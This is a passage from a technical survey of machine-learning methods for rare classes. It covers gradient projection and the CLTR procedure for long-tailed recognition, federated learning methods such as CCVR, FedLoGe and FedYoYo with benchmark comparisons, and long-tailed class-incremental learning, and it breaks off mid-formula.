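Gradient projection changes the update instead of adding a penalty. Orthogonal gradient descent, the predecessor of the method described below, stores gradients from earlier tasks and removes from each new gradient the part that lies along them. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), this takes a lot of memory because each stored gradient has as many entries as the network has weights.

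Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a more compact record. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the gradient of the loss for that matrix is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the error signal from the layers above. A weight change $\Delta W$ alters the layer's response to an old input by $\Delta W\,x_{\text{old}}$. This is zero if the new input is perpendicular to the old one. Their method, GPM, therefore stores the main directions of the old inputs to each layer:

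1. After a stage, it passes a random sample of training images through the network and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $R$.
2. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which these inputs are largest. GPM keeps the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of their total squared length, such as 95%, and stores them as the columns of a matrix $M$.
3. In later stages, it replaces each gradient $G$ with $G - G M M^{\top}$, which has no component along the stored directions.
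4. After each later stage, it adds the main directions that $M$ does not yet cover.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and the old images use only the first, so the stored direction is $(1,0)$. A new image has the input $(0.8, 0.6)$. Without protection, the update is proportional to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and changes the response to the old input $(1,0)$ by 0.8 units and the response to the new image by 1 unit. Projection removes the part of the update along the stored direction, leaving $(0, 0.6)$. The response to the old input then stays the same, but the response to the new image changes by only 0.36 units, so the network learns about a third as much from the new image per step.

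If the new input lay entirely along $(1,0)$, the layer could not learn from it. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, these methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Rare classes often overlap with common ones. An image of a pangolin, for example, shows legs, a tail and a background like those in images of many other animals. In head-to-tail order, the rarest classes also arrive last, when the fewest directions are left for learning.

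Scaled gradient projection (SGP), which Saha and Roy introduced in 2023, relaxes the constraint by removing the whole component along the most important stored directions but only part of it along the others. If it removed half of the component in the example, the update would be $(0.4, 0.6)$. The response to the old input would change by 0.4 units and the response to the new image by 0.68, so the network would give up some stability for plasticity.

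GPM can also fail to protect rare classes because of how it selects the directions to store. At a threshold of 95%, it can discard a direction used only for pangolins, because the five pangolin images contribute very little to the total squared length. Later training could then freely change the model's response to pangolins.

### Replay and the return of imbalance

Saha and colleagues trace replay to work on rehearsal in 1995. Some later versions generate artificial examples instead of storing real ones. Of the four approaches, only replay lets the network keep comparing old and new classes directly, so the network can learn the boundary between them as well as preserve earlier knowledge.

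For long-tailed data, the difficulty is choosing how much to replay. If CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor (IF) of 100 is divided into 50 head and 50 tail classes, the tail has about 950 images and the head about 9,900. The training mixture in the tail stage then depends on the number of images replayed per head class:

| Images replayed per head class | Tail's share of the mixture | Largest class divided by smallest |
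|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 5 | 79% | 10 |
| 20 | 49% | 10 |
| 50 | 27% | 10 |
| 100 | 17% | 20 |
| All | 9% | 100 |

Storing more images covers more of the variety within each head class, which reduces forgetting. But the stored images then take up more of every batch, and if all head images are included, the tail stage is a continuation of joint training. About 20 images per head class give the head and tail halves equal weight. Beyond that, extra images protect the head classes but hurt the tail classes, unless the batches or the loss correct for class size.

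Molahasani and colleagues varied the memory size in FOSTER, a method that expands the network for each new stage and then compresses it. Accuracy improved with more stored images per class up to a point and then leveled off. They expected a larger memory to reduce forgetting but worsen the imbalance. The plateau could mean that losses on rare classes canceled out gains on common ones, but confirming this would require separate accuracies for the two groups.

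### A bound on the balanced loss

Molahasani and colleagues combine protection of outputs and protection of weights in one objective. For two stages, with $\theta_H^*$ for the weights after the head stage, it is

$$L_{\text{CL}}(\theta) = L_T(\theta) + \alpha\,D_{\Phi}(h_\theta, z) + \beta\,D_{\Psi}(\theta, \theta_H^*).$$

The first term is the average loss on the tail. The second measures how far the network's outputs $h_\theta$ have moved from stored head outputs $z$, as in distillation. The third measures how far the weights have moved, as in EWC. Both $D$ terms are Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

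The goal in long-tailed recognition is a low balanced loss, $L_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac12 L_H + \tfrac12 L_T$. Molahasani and colleagues prove that

$$L_{\text{bal}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{CL}}(\theta) + \tfrac12 L_H(\theta_H^*)$$

if either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is large enough and certain conditions hold in a neighborhood of $\theta_H^*$. Protecting the weights requires two conditions. The head loss may rise by at most $\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_H^*\rVert^2$, and the weight term must be at least $\frac{m}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_H^*\rVert^2$. The threshold is then $\beta\ge\kappa/(2m)$. Protecting the outputs requires that the rise in head loss be at most $c$ times the output term, and the threshold is $\alpha\ge c/2$.

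The proof for the weight term is short:

1. Adding and subtracting the old head loss splits the balanced loss into $\tfrac12 L_T(\theta)$, half the rise in head loss since the head stage, and the constant $\tfrac12 L_H(\theta_H^*)$.
2. Losses cannot be negative, so $\tfrac12 L_T$ is at most $L_T$, the first term of the objective.
3. By the two conditions, half the rise in head loss is at most $\frac{\kappa}{2m}D_\Psi$, and therefore at most $\beta D_\Psi$ once $\beta$ reaches the threshold.

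EWC may miss its threshold, although Molahasani and colleagues consider the thresholds easy to meet. They measured $\kappa\approx0.2$ and set $m$ to about 1, which suits a penalty of equal strength on all weights. This gave a threshold of 0.1 for $\beta$, and their EWC runs used 10. However, EWC's penalty can be much weaker on some weights than on others, and $m$ depends on the weakest. With $\beta=10$, $m$ must be at least 0.01, and training a model until its predictions are confident can push many importance scores below that. The output condition is more plausible if the method compares outputs on head images. Learning without Forgetting compares them on new images, where the outputs may stay the same while the head loss rises.

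An upper bound also gives only a limited guarantee. A low objective within the neighborhood means the balanced loss is low too, but nothing ensures that training will reach a low objective or stay in the neighborhood. Lowering the objective lowers the bound, but the balanced loss can still rise as long as it stays below the bound. The losses are also measured on training data, so a network that memorized five photographs of pangolins could have a very low bound and still fail on new photographs.

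The bound also holds for a frozen network that gets every tail image wrong. If the weights stay at $\theta_H^*$, both protective terms are zero and the right-hand side exceeds the balanced loss by half the tail loss.

Molahasani and colleagues checked the inequality while training networks on CIFAR-100-LT with three random seeds, measuring both sides at 11 points in the 100-epoch tail stage. It held at all 33 checkpoints with Learning without Forgetting and at all 33 with EWC, but at none without protection. In the unprotected runs the objective is just the tail loss, so the inequality fails whenever the head loss exceeds the tail loss by more than the small head loss left after the first stage. Those failures are another sign that the network forgot the head classes.

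The protected runs show more about how tight the bound is. The smallest gap between its two sides was 0.07 with EWC and 2.25 with Learning without Forgetting. In the latter case, the bound never guaranteed a balanced loss below 2.25, which corresponds to a probability of only about 10% for the correct class. The check also can't show whether the weights stayed in the neighborhood that the theorem requires, because the size of that neighborhood is unknown.

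### Learning classes from most to least frequent

The theorem motivates a training procedure, Continual Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition (CLTR). It sorts the classes by number of training images, divides them into consecutive groups and trains on the largest classes first. It then adds one group at a time, using any existing method to protect the earlier groups. This order follows from the finding that joint training already ends near a head-only solution, which is also why the first stage may use the whole dataset instead of just the head.

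Molahasani and colleagues tested the order with SGP on CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100:

| Order | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Head to tail | 50.7 |
| Tail to head | 36.0 |
| Random | 32.3 |

Both alternatives scored below the 38.3% reported for plain joint training, so protecting earlier classes is not enough to make sequential training worthwhile. This is probably because the first stage determines the features. A network that starts with the tail classes learns its features from about a tenth of the images, and SGP then limits how much the head-class images can improve them.

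After the tail stage with SGP, the network classified 42 of 60 head classes more accurately than the plain jointly trained network did, although that stage used no head images. Molahasani and colleagues interpret this as backward transfer, meaning that training on tail images improved the network's recognition of head classes. The test set has only 100 images per class, so some of these gains may be noise, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce gains in 42 of 60 classes.

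Moving decision boundaries could produce the same result. The 60 head classes differ in size by a factor of about 15, and the plain network favors the largest of them. Molahasani and colleagues report that the lengths of the classes' output weights became much more similar during the tail stage. If the largest classes lost the most influence, the network would correctly classify some images from smaller head classes that it had assigned to larger ones, even if its features had not improved. A linear probe before and after the tail stage would help distinguish this explanation from an improvement in the features.

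The SGP run also started from the plain network's weights, so the model had already trained on tail images before the tail stage. The tail stage was therefore closer to a second stage of rebalancing than to learning new classes, and the results may not apply to a network that has not seen tail images before.

### How many stages to use

More stages make the classes within each stage more equal in size, but every transition brings some forgetting. Molahasani and colleagues choose the number of stages $N$ that minimizes

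$$2B\left(1-\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{R}}\right) + (N-1)\,\eta,$$

where $R$ is the imbalance factor within each stage, $B$ is an upper limit on the loss of any class and $\eta$ is the forgetting per transition. The first term limits the harm from imbalance within a stage. For class sizes that decay exponentially, the best boundaries give every stage the same imbalance factor, $R=\mathrm{IF}^{1/N}$. At an overall IF of 100, the formula gives:

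| Stages | Imbalance factor within each stage | First term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.64 $B$ |
| 2 | 10 | 1.04 $B$ |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.73 $B$ |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.56 $B$ |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.45 $B$ |

Moving from one stage to two is worthwhile if the transition adds less than about $0.60B$ in forgetting, while moving from three to four is worthwhile only if it adds less than $0.17B$. One can estimate $\eta$ by running a short trial transition and measuring how much the loss on earlier classes rises. Following this reasoning, Molahasani and colleagues used two stages for EWC, Learning without Forgetting, GPM and SGP. They used four for FOSTER and for TPL, which predicts which stage an image's class came from.

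The tests support the rule for boundaries better than the rule for the number of stages. With SGP and two stages, accuracy was 49.7% when the head and tail had 50 classes each, 46.0% when the head had 20 and 44.7% when it had 80. With FOSTER, four stages gave the best result, but accuracy changed little even with 30. The formula also comes from a worst-case bound and does not account for classes with too few images to learn from, a problem that no choice of stages can fix.

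### Comparison with ordinary long-tail methods

Molahasani and colleagues compare CLTR with published methods that train on long-tailed data without borrowing from continual learning. The table gives overall accuracies in percent for some of them:

| Method | CIFAR-100-LT, IF 100 | CIFAR-100-LT, IF 10 | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 38.3 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| Logit adjustment | 42.0 | 57.7 | not listed |
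| Rescaled output weights (τ-norm) | 47.7 | 63.8 | 49.4 |
| Balanced self-distillation | 50.6 | 64.0 | not listed |
| Weight decay with capped weights | 53.4 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| CLTR with EWC | 44.4 | 58.8 | 48.9 |
| CLTR with Learning without Forgetting | 45.1 | 58.7 | 47.6 |
| CLTR with GPM | 48.3 | 64.7 | 51.7 |
| CLTR with FOSTER | 48.7 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
| CLTR with TPL | 48.4 | 62.1 | 53.9 |
| CLTR with SGP | 50.7 | 67.2 | 53.2 |

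Every version of CLTR clearly beats plain training, but on CIFAR-100-LT the best ordinary method leads the best version by 2.7 points at an IF of 100. It also leads at an IF of 10, and the two are level on ImageNet-LT. SGP leads by 0.3 points at an IF of 50, and TPL leads by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10-LT at an IF of 100. Balanced contrastive learning (BCL), which is missing from the CIFAR-100-LT comparison, reached about 52% at an IF of 100 in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

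Molahasani and colleagues separately list methods that use several networks, stronger image variation or extra pretraining, because these are trained differently. These four methods reach between 54.0% and 56.6% on ImageNet-LT, and all of them beat CLTR. Leaving them out of the main comparison is reasonable, but the remaining methods aren't all trained the same way either, so gaps of one or two points between them mean little.

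SGP is the best version of CLTR on CIFAR-100-LT, and TPL is the best on ImageNet-LT. Picking the best version for each dataset from its test results therefore overestimates what a single method can do. SGP and GPM alter the gradient instead of adding a term to the loss, and Molahasani and colleagues give no $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for them, so the theorem does not directly explain why SGP outperforms EWC and Learning without Forgetting.

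The extra computation is moderate. Compared with weight decay with capped weights on the same hardware, Learning without Forgetting took 14% longer, EWC 25% longer and SGP 35% longer. When all the data are available at once, the simpler weight-decay method gives similar or better accuracy. CLTR is more useful when the head data are no longer available or a finished model has to learn rare classes later, but its main benchmark results don't cover that case. They also include only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how much each version gained on the tail or lost on the head.

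## Federated methods for data with rare classes

CLTR starts by sorting the classes by size, which is easy when all the data are in one place. A federated server has no access to the images and often no access to each client's class counts, so it can't simply draw rare classes more often or adjust their logits. *Federated Learning on Heterogeneous and Long-Tailed Data via Classifier Re-Training* gives the example of hospitals that train a diagnosis model together. Some diseases are rare everywhere, and each hospital has a different mix of diseases. Sharing class counts would disclose how many patients a hospital has with each disease.

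Clients can't solve the problem alone either, because their own class counts can be misleading. Suppose a client has 90 pictures of pangolins and 10 of dogs, while all clients together have 100 of pangolins and 5,000 of dogs. If the client weights classes by how rare they are in its own data, each dog picture counts nine times as much as each pangolin picture. Weighting by the global counts would instead make each pangolin picture count 50 times as much as each dog picture. Creating extra examples of rare classes on the clients is also risky. *Towards Federated Long-Tailed Graph Learning* (2026) warns that for graph data, where examples are linked to one another, this often amplifies noise on clients with little data.

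FedNTD and Flashback limit what clients forget, but their main tests used classes of equal overall size. The methods below are for a fixed set of classes that may differ in overall size and be unevenly spread across clients.

### Retraining the output layer on synthetic features

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, looked for the part of the network that label skew affects most. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1, then compared the clients' models layer by layer on the same test images. The models differed most at the output layer. In a related experiment, retraining only that layer on all the training data raised the global model's accuracy from 58.6% to 64.7%.

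Those data were balanced overall. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor (IF) of 100, Shang and colleagues retrained each part of the network in turn on 100 images per class. Retraining the output layer again gave the largest gain, about 15 points. But the two rarest classes have only about 83 and 50 training images, so the retraining set must have contained repeated images or images from outside the training data. If it contained outside images, part of the gain came from new data.

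Since a server can't collect real images, both teams retrain the output layer on synthetic features, which are artificial stand-ins for what the feature extractor computes from an image. Luo and colleagues' method, CCVR, does this once, after federated training has ended:

1. The server sends the finished feature extractor to every client.
2. For each class $c$, client $k$ computes the features of its $N_{c,k}$ images. It sends their number, their mean $\mu_{c,k}$ and their covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together.
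3. The server combines these into one mean and one covariance matrix per class. With $N_c$ for the total number of images, the mean is

$$\mu_c=\sum_k \frac{N_{c,k}}{N_c}\,\mu_{c,k}.$$

4. It draws artificial features for each class from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance, and retrains the output layer on them. Drawing equally many for every class removes the preference for common ones.

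In the CIFAR-10 test, CCVR reached 62.7% accuracy, achieving about two thirds of the gain from retraining on real data. On CIFAR-100, it added only 0.4 points, but retraining on all the real data added only 0.6, so the features limited the improvement. This limit is likely to be severe for rare classes. A covariance matrix estimated from five images has rank four at most, so the artificial features vary in at most four directions around the mean, however many the server draws.

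The retraining tests also showed that a model can learn good features and still have low accuracy. At an $\alpha$ of 0.05, MOON, which keeps the clients' features close to those of the global model, was 2.4 points less accurate than federated averaging. After Luo and colleagues retrained the output layers of both models on real data, MOON was 0.6 points more accurate.

CReFF, the method of Shang and colleagues, builds its synthetic features from gradients during training:

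1. In each round, the server sends the global model and a second output layer that uses the same features.
2. Clients train the global model as usual. For each class they hold, they also compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to the second output layer, and send it to the server.
3. The server averages these gradients over the clients that hold the class. It then adjusts 100 synthetic features per class, which start as random noise, until they produce gradients in nearly the same direction.
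4. The server retrains the second output layer on the synthetic features and uses it in the final model.

On CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100, CReFF reached 34.7% accuracy, compared with 33.4% for CCVR and 30.3% for federated averaging. On ImageNet-LT, it improved accuracy in all three groups and raised the few group from 7.1% to 10.3%. The average in step 3 counts every client equally, which is a weakness for rare classes because a noisy gradient from a single pangolin picture has as much influence as one from 50 pictures.

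### Balancing the gradients

*Fed-GraB* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) corrects the imbalance during local training and estimates which classes are rare without asking for counts. Networks tend to develop longer output-weight vectors for common classes, so the method uses the length of each class's vector in the global model to estimate how common the class is. In the paper's tests, this identified more than 90% of the rare classes after about 70 rounds.

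Their method then balances the pushes on each logit. In the earlier example with 99 head images and one tail image, the tail logit received a total upward push of 0.5 and a total downward push of 49.5. Fed-GraB counteracts this as follows:

1. For each class, the client keeps running totals of the upward and downward pushes. The error $e_t$ is the gap between the two totals after update $t$.
2. A controller of the type common in industrial machinery computes a correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change:

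$$u_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{s\le t} e_s + K_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1}).$$

3. The client converts $u_t$ into two multipliers. If downward pushes have dominated, it strengthens the upward ones and weakens the downward ones.
4. In each update, it applies the multipliers with a probability that is higher for classes with a lower estimated frequency.

Step 4 is meant to spare the common classes from the multipliers, but it may rarely do so when there are many classes. If the estimated frequencies add up to 1, as the description suggests, then with 100 classes the average class is spared in only 1% of updates.

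### Fixed and separate output layers

*No Fear of Classifier Biases* (2023) introduces FedETF, which does not train the output layer and instead gives each class a fixed weight vector. All the vectors have the same length and are as far apart as possible, with the same angle between any two. For $C$ classes, the cosine of that angle is $-1/(C-1)$, so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes, 96.4 for ten and 90.6 for 100. The arrangement is modeled on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training on balanced data, in which the features of each class gather around their mean and the class means spread out evenly.

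All clients use the same fixed layer. As with FedDr+, they train only the layers below it, and the server averages those layers. A client without pangolin pictures can still move its features away from the pangolin weights, and head classes still dominate the gradients under ordinary cross-entropy, so FedETF also changes the loss.

The equal angles may not matter much. In *FedLoGe*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared several fixed layers on CIFAR-100-LT. The layer with equal angles reached 38.3% accuracy, and five kinds of random layer reached 33.7% to 39.0%. This is not surprising with 100 classes, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are already nearly perpendicular. Setting many weights to zero helped more. Random layers with zeros reached 41.2% to 42.4%, and their own layer, which has both zeros and nearly equal angles, reached 42.5%. They think the zeros help the network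 ignore weak, noisy features.

Their method, FedLoGe, uses such a layer only to train the features, and adds two other output layers for the decisions:

1. Clients train the feature extractor with the fixed layer on top.
2. They then hold the features still and train a shared output layer and a private one.
3. The server averages the feature extractors and the shared layers. Each private layer stays on its client.
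4. After the last round, the server divides each class's weights in the shared layer by their length, which reduces the preference for common classes.
5. Each client multiplies its copy of the shared weights by the lengths from its private layer, which restores a preference for the classes it sees most.

The same features thus serve a balanced global model and clients with different needs. The team tested both of its methods on iNaturalist-160k, a naturally long-tailed set of 160,000 pictures of 1,023 species. The table gives the global models' accuracies in percent:

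| Training | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, *Fed-GraB* experiments | 59.6 | 42.5 | 24.2 | 43.4 |
| Fed-GraB | 52.7 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 45.1 |
| Federated averaging, *FedLoGe* experiments | 59.1 | 41.8 | 23.8 | 42.5 |
| FedLoGe | 51.9 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 50.3 |

Both methods lost about seven points on the many group, but FedLoGe gained 23.5 points on the few group and Fed-GraB gained 13. With FedLoGe, clients can avoid the loss on common classes by using their own models, which averaged 75.9% on test data with each client's own class mix, compared with 59.0% for federated averaging.

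Xiao and colleagues report even better results for Fed-GraB on CIFAR-100-LT, with gains in all three groups, but the group accuracies are inconsistent with the overall accuracy. With the group sizes that fit eight of the other methods in the same table, Fed-GraB's overall accuracy would be almost 44%, not the reported 41.1%.

### Self-distillation with logit adjustment

FedYoYo, which Yan, Li and colleagues, in *You Are Your Own Best Teacher* (2025), introduced, combines a correction of the boundary with a way to learn better features:

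1. A client makes two versions of each picture, one with light changes such as cropping and flipping and one with strong changes.
2. It trains on the labels of both. If the model classifies the light version correctly, the client also trains the model to give the strong version the same probabilities.
3. It applies logit adjustment to all these probabilities, with class weights that mix its own distribution $\pi_k$ and the global one $\pi_g$:

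$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=(1-\gamma)\,\pi_g+\gamma\,\pi_k.$$

4. It sends $\pi_k$ to the server along with its model, and the server averages the distributions to estimate $\pi_g$.

The distributions adjust the count of each class for correlation between its pictures' features. Within a batch, $n$ pictures of a class count as $n$ if their features are uncorrelated, but as only one if they are perfectly correlated, so near-duplicates add little to the count.

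Yan and colleagues tested the components separately on CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100. Accuracies are in percent:

| Components | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 31.9 | 7.5 | 33.3 |
| Logit adjustment | 51.5 | 34.4 | 21.1 | 36.4 |
| Strong changes and self-distillation | 65.3 | 42.7 | 13.9 | 42.0 |
| Strong changes and logit adjustment | 56.0 | 42.5 | 27.3 | 41.7 |
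| All three | 60.3 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 46.1 |

Logit adjustment alone raised accuracy by 13.6 points on the few group and lowered it by 5.4 points on the many group. Strong changes and self-distillation improved all three groups, which suggests that they improved the features and did not only move the decision boundary. With all three components, accuracy on common classes was still 3.4 points higher than at the start.

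Yan and colleagues also report that FedYoYo beats centralized training with logit adjustment, which reached 41.6%. But the centralized model was apparently trained without the strong changes or self-distillation, so the comparison doesn't show that federated training is better.

### What the uploads can reveal

Even plain federated averaging leaks information about clients' data. Xiao and colleagues note in both papers that attackers can try to reconstruct training data from the updates that clients send. Luo and colleagues also found that, early in training, each client's longest output weight vectors belonged to the classes with the most images. A server could therefore estimate a client's common classes from its model, much as Fed-GraB does for the whole federation. FedETF removes this clue because its output layer never changes.

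FedETF, Fed-GraB and FedLoGe are designed to require no uploads beyond the model. CCVR sends class counts openly, and FedYoYo sends an estimate of the class distribution. CReFF sends no counts, but each client sends gradients only for the classes it holds, which reveals what those classes are. If the client is a hospital, this could disclose that it has treated someone with a particular rare disease.

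Averages protect rare classes least. If a client has one picture $x$ of a pangolin, the mean that it sends in CCVR is the exact feature vector $\phi(x)$ of that picture. In CReFF, the gradient for the output weights of class $j$ is

$$\bigl(p_j(x)-\mathbf 1[j=c]\bigr)\,\phi(x),$$

so every row of the upload is a multiple of the feature vector, and the server learns its direction. Shang and colleagues argue that the server cannot undo the averaging, but with a single picture there is nothing to undo. Such cases are likely in CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100, where the clients share five pictures of the rarest class.

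Yan and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the uploaded distributions. Noise strong enough to hide one patient would also hide the difference between one case and none, so it would probably weaken the correction for the rarest classes.

### The FedLTLib benchmark

Each of these papers used its own networks and settings. Lin and Wang designed their September 2026 benchmark, FedLTLib, to compare the methods on equal terms. They tested federated averaging, three general methods for skewed data and nine that they categorize as specialized for rare classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used IFs of 10, 50 and 100, with an $\alpha$ of 0.5. They don't name the network or report the spread across repeated runs.

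Three of the nine specialized methods need a brief introduction. *FEDIC* (2022) treats the clients' models as an ensemble and distils its outputs into one model, after correcting them with logit adjustment and a learned gating network. RUCR aligns the clients' features and corrects the output layer, and CLIP2FL takes guidance from a large pretrained model. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 at an IF of 100, with the overall accuracies that Yan and colleagues measured at the same IF and $\alpha$ in the last column:

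| Method | Head | Middle | Tail | All | All, Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 61.2 | 28.2 | 6.1 | 40.6 | 31.6 |
| CCVR | 61.7 | 32.9 | 10.8 | 42.9 | 34.7 |
| CReFF | 47.6 | 27.7 | 10.1 | 34.1 | 32.9 |
| FedETF | 51.9 | 26.1 | 6.7 | 35.3 | 33.2 |
| RUCR | 60.3 | 27.1 | 7.8 | 39.2 | 27.6 |
| CLIP2FL | 53.6 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 38.2 | not tested |
| FedIC | 35.2 | 34.0 | 23.2 | 31.3 | 33.7 |
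| Fed-GraB | 64.9 | 27.9 | 8.3 | 41.9 | 33.5 |
| FedLoGe | 79.8 | 48.9 | 15.1 | 45.0 | 42.6 |
| FedYoYo | 67.5 | 45.7 | 26.4 | 52.8 | 46.1 |

FedLoGe's group scores are not comparable with those of the other methods. A split into 50 head, 30 middle and 20 tail classes fits the benchmark's scores at an IF of 10 and those of every other method here, but it would give FedLoGe an overall score of 57.6% instead of 45.0%. The FedLoGe paper mentions cut-offs of 75% and 95%. If these are shares of the training images, the head has 30 classes, the middle 31 and the tail 39, which gives exactly 45.0%. FedLoGe's tail score therefore includes classes with up to 29 images, while the other methods' tail classes have at most 12.

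FedIC and FedYoYo improve the tail by similar amounts but have opposite effects on the head. Compared with federated averaging, FedIC gained 17 points on the tail but lost 26 on the head, while FedYoYo gained 20 on the tail and six on the head. CCVR also improved all three groups, but by less than five points each.

A shift in the decision boundary is unlikely to explain all of FedIC's loss of accuracy. At an imbalance factor of 10, FedIC was less accurate than federated averaging in every group (43.5% compared with 73.8%, 41.7% with 55.5%, and 36.5% with 39.2%). Weaker features or a smaller network would explain this better.

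Five of the nine specialized methods (CReFF, FedETF, RUCR, CLIP2FL and FedIC) had lower overall accuracy than federated averaging. On CIFAR-10 at the same IF, only CReFF had lower accuracy. Lin and Wang attribute CReFF's result to noisy gradients from clients with few rare-class images. But Yan and colleagues found CReFF, FedETF and FedIC slightly better than federated averaging on CIFAR-100-LT. CReFF's accuracy is similar in all three sources, at 34.1% in FedLTLib, 32.9% in Yan and colleagues' tests and 34.7% in its own paper. The accuracy of federated averaging varies far more, from about 30% to 41%.

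FedYoYo has the highest overall accuracy in both sets of tests, which makes it the best supported of these methods on CIFAR-100-LT. On Tiny ImageNet at an IF of 50, however, it reached 37.6% overall, behind FedLoGe at 42.0% and Fed-GraB at 40.3%. Its tail accuracy was still much higher than Fed-GraB's, at 26.4% compared with 11.1%.

### Memory, computation and communication

FedLTLib's memory figures suggest a reason for the conflicting results. Federated averaging needed 291 MB of graphics memory, CReFF 101 MB and FedETF 86 MB. CReFF's clients do everything federated averaging requires and more, so they should not need two-thirds less memory. Lin and Wang attribute FedETF's low figure to the missing gradients for the output layer. But with 100 classes and 512 features, that layer has only 51,200 weights, which take up about 0.2 MB.

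The methods may have run on different networks, perhaps those of their original papers, which would explain the figures. Shang and colleagues used an eight-layer network for CReFF on CIFAR-100-LT, while Xiao and colleagues used a 34-layer network for Fed-GraB and FedLoGe. Fed-GraB and FedLoGe needed the most memory in FedLTLib, at 2.61 GB and 1.77 GB. If the networks did differ, part of the accuracy ranking reflects network size.

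Direct measurements of computation and running time are more informative. Yan and colleagues counted about 1,000 billion operations per round for federated averaging, 1,720 billion for FedYoYo and 2,370 billion for Fed-GraB. Xiao and colleagues measured 3 minutes 19 seconds per round for FedLoGe, only eight seconds more than for federated averaging. The server also took 12 minutes to build the fixed layer, which it does only once.

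The extra uploads range from negligible to larger than the model. FedYoYo adds one number per class. CCVR's covariance matrices contain about 13 million distinct numbers for 100 classes and 512 features, although clients send them only once. Lin and Wang give a much lower estimate, which is consistent with a version that sends only the variance of each feature. The number of values in CReFF's gradients grows with the square of the number of classes. A client that holds all 1,023 species of iNaturalist-160k, with 2,048 features, would send more than two billion numbers in every round. Xiao and colleagues left CReFF out of their tests on that dataset because of memory problems.

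### When the test data are not balanced

A balanced test gives every class equal weight, but a hospital may see mostly common diseases or specialize in rare ones. *GTAFL* (November 2026), a study of federated learning on medical images, therefore treats the class mix of the test data as unknown. It considers test data with the same long tail as the training data, with equally common classes, or with a reversed tail in which the rarest training classes are the most common.

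The choice of test data can change which method looks better. Applying the group scores from FedLTLib to these mixes gives a rough estimate for CIFAR-100 at an IF of 100:

| Method | Same mix as training | Equal classes | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 58% | 41% | 18% |
| FedIC | 35% | 31% | 28% |
| FedYoYo | 65% | 53% | 36% |

FedIC would do far worse than federated averaging on the training mix but clearly better on the reversed mix. FedYoYo would do best on all three mixes because it improved every group.

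Which classes are rare can also differ from client to client. *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), which starts from pretrained models, criticizes earlier methods for aiming only for a single balanced global model. FedLoGe is an exception because each client can adapt the shared output layer to its own classes without changing the features that all clients use.

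## When new classes keep arriving with few examples

The federated methods for rare classes assume a fixed list of classes, but in practice the list often grows. A wildlife camera survey, for example, starts with the common species and adds rare ones as they turn up. The model then has to learn one class after another from few examples while still recognizing all the earlier ones.

### The long-tailed benchmark

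Xialei Liu and colleagues introduced the usual test for this problem in *Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning* (2022). In its most common form, a network first trains on 50 classes of CIFAR-100-LT, then on the other 50 in five or ten stages. It must then distinguish all 100 classes on a balanced test set. Classes arrive in order from most examples to fewest in the ordered version, and in random order in the shuffled version, where every stage mixes common and rare classes.

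At an imbalance factor (IF) of 100, the first stage of the ordered version contains about 90% of the images. If five more stages follow, the second stage has about 400 images and the last has about 60. In the shuffled version, a stage of ten classes has about 1,100 images on average.

The ordered version tests the trade-off most cleanly because it separates forgetting common classes from failing to learn rare ones. Any drop in accuracy on the first 50 classes is a loss on common classes, and accuracy on the later classes shows how well the network learns from few images. In the shuffled version, an old class with low accuracy may be a rare one that the network never learned. Even in the ordered version, separating the effect of arriving late from that of having few images requires a comparison with joint training.

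Overall accuracy hides this advantage. A network that correctly classifies 60% of the test examples from the first 50 classes and learns none of the later ones would score 30% on the whole test, which is close to what several published methods achieve.

### Scaling the outputs and reweighting the gradients

Liu and colleagues corrected the output layer in a second training step, using learnable weight scaling. In its simplest form, this technique keeps the features and output weights fixed and learns one multiplier per class on batches in which all classes appear equally often. If an image of a rare class has a logit of 2.5 for that class and 3 for a common one, a multiplier of 1.3 for the rare class raises its logit to 3.25 and corrects the prediction. The technique can't help a class with poor features because it moves only the decision boundary.

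Gradient reweighting, which Jiangpeng He introduced at the CVPR conference in 2024, acts during training and can therefore also affect the features. It keeps a running total $G_c$ of the size of the gradients from each class and multiplies new gradients from class $c$ by

$$w_c=\frac{\min_j G_j}{G_c}.$$

If the total is 50 for dogs and 2 for pangolins, gradients from dog images are scaled down to 4% of their original size, and those from pangolin images are left unchanged. He also found that common classes lost more accuracy in later stages than rare ones, because more of their training data had become unavailable. His method therefore adds a distillation loss that accounts for how much data each class has lost.

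Sakai and Hotta (2026), in *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning*, make two additions to gradient reweighting. The first sets the strength of distillation, because strong distillation from a model that knows mainly common classes can hold back the rare ones. In epoch $t$ of a stage with $T$ epochs, the strength is

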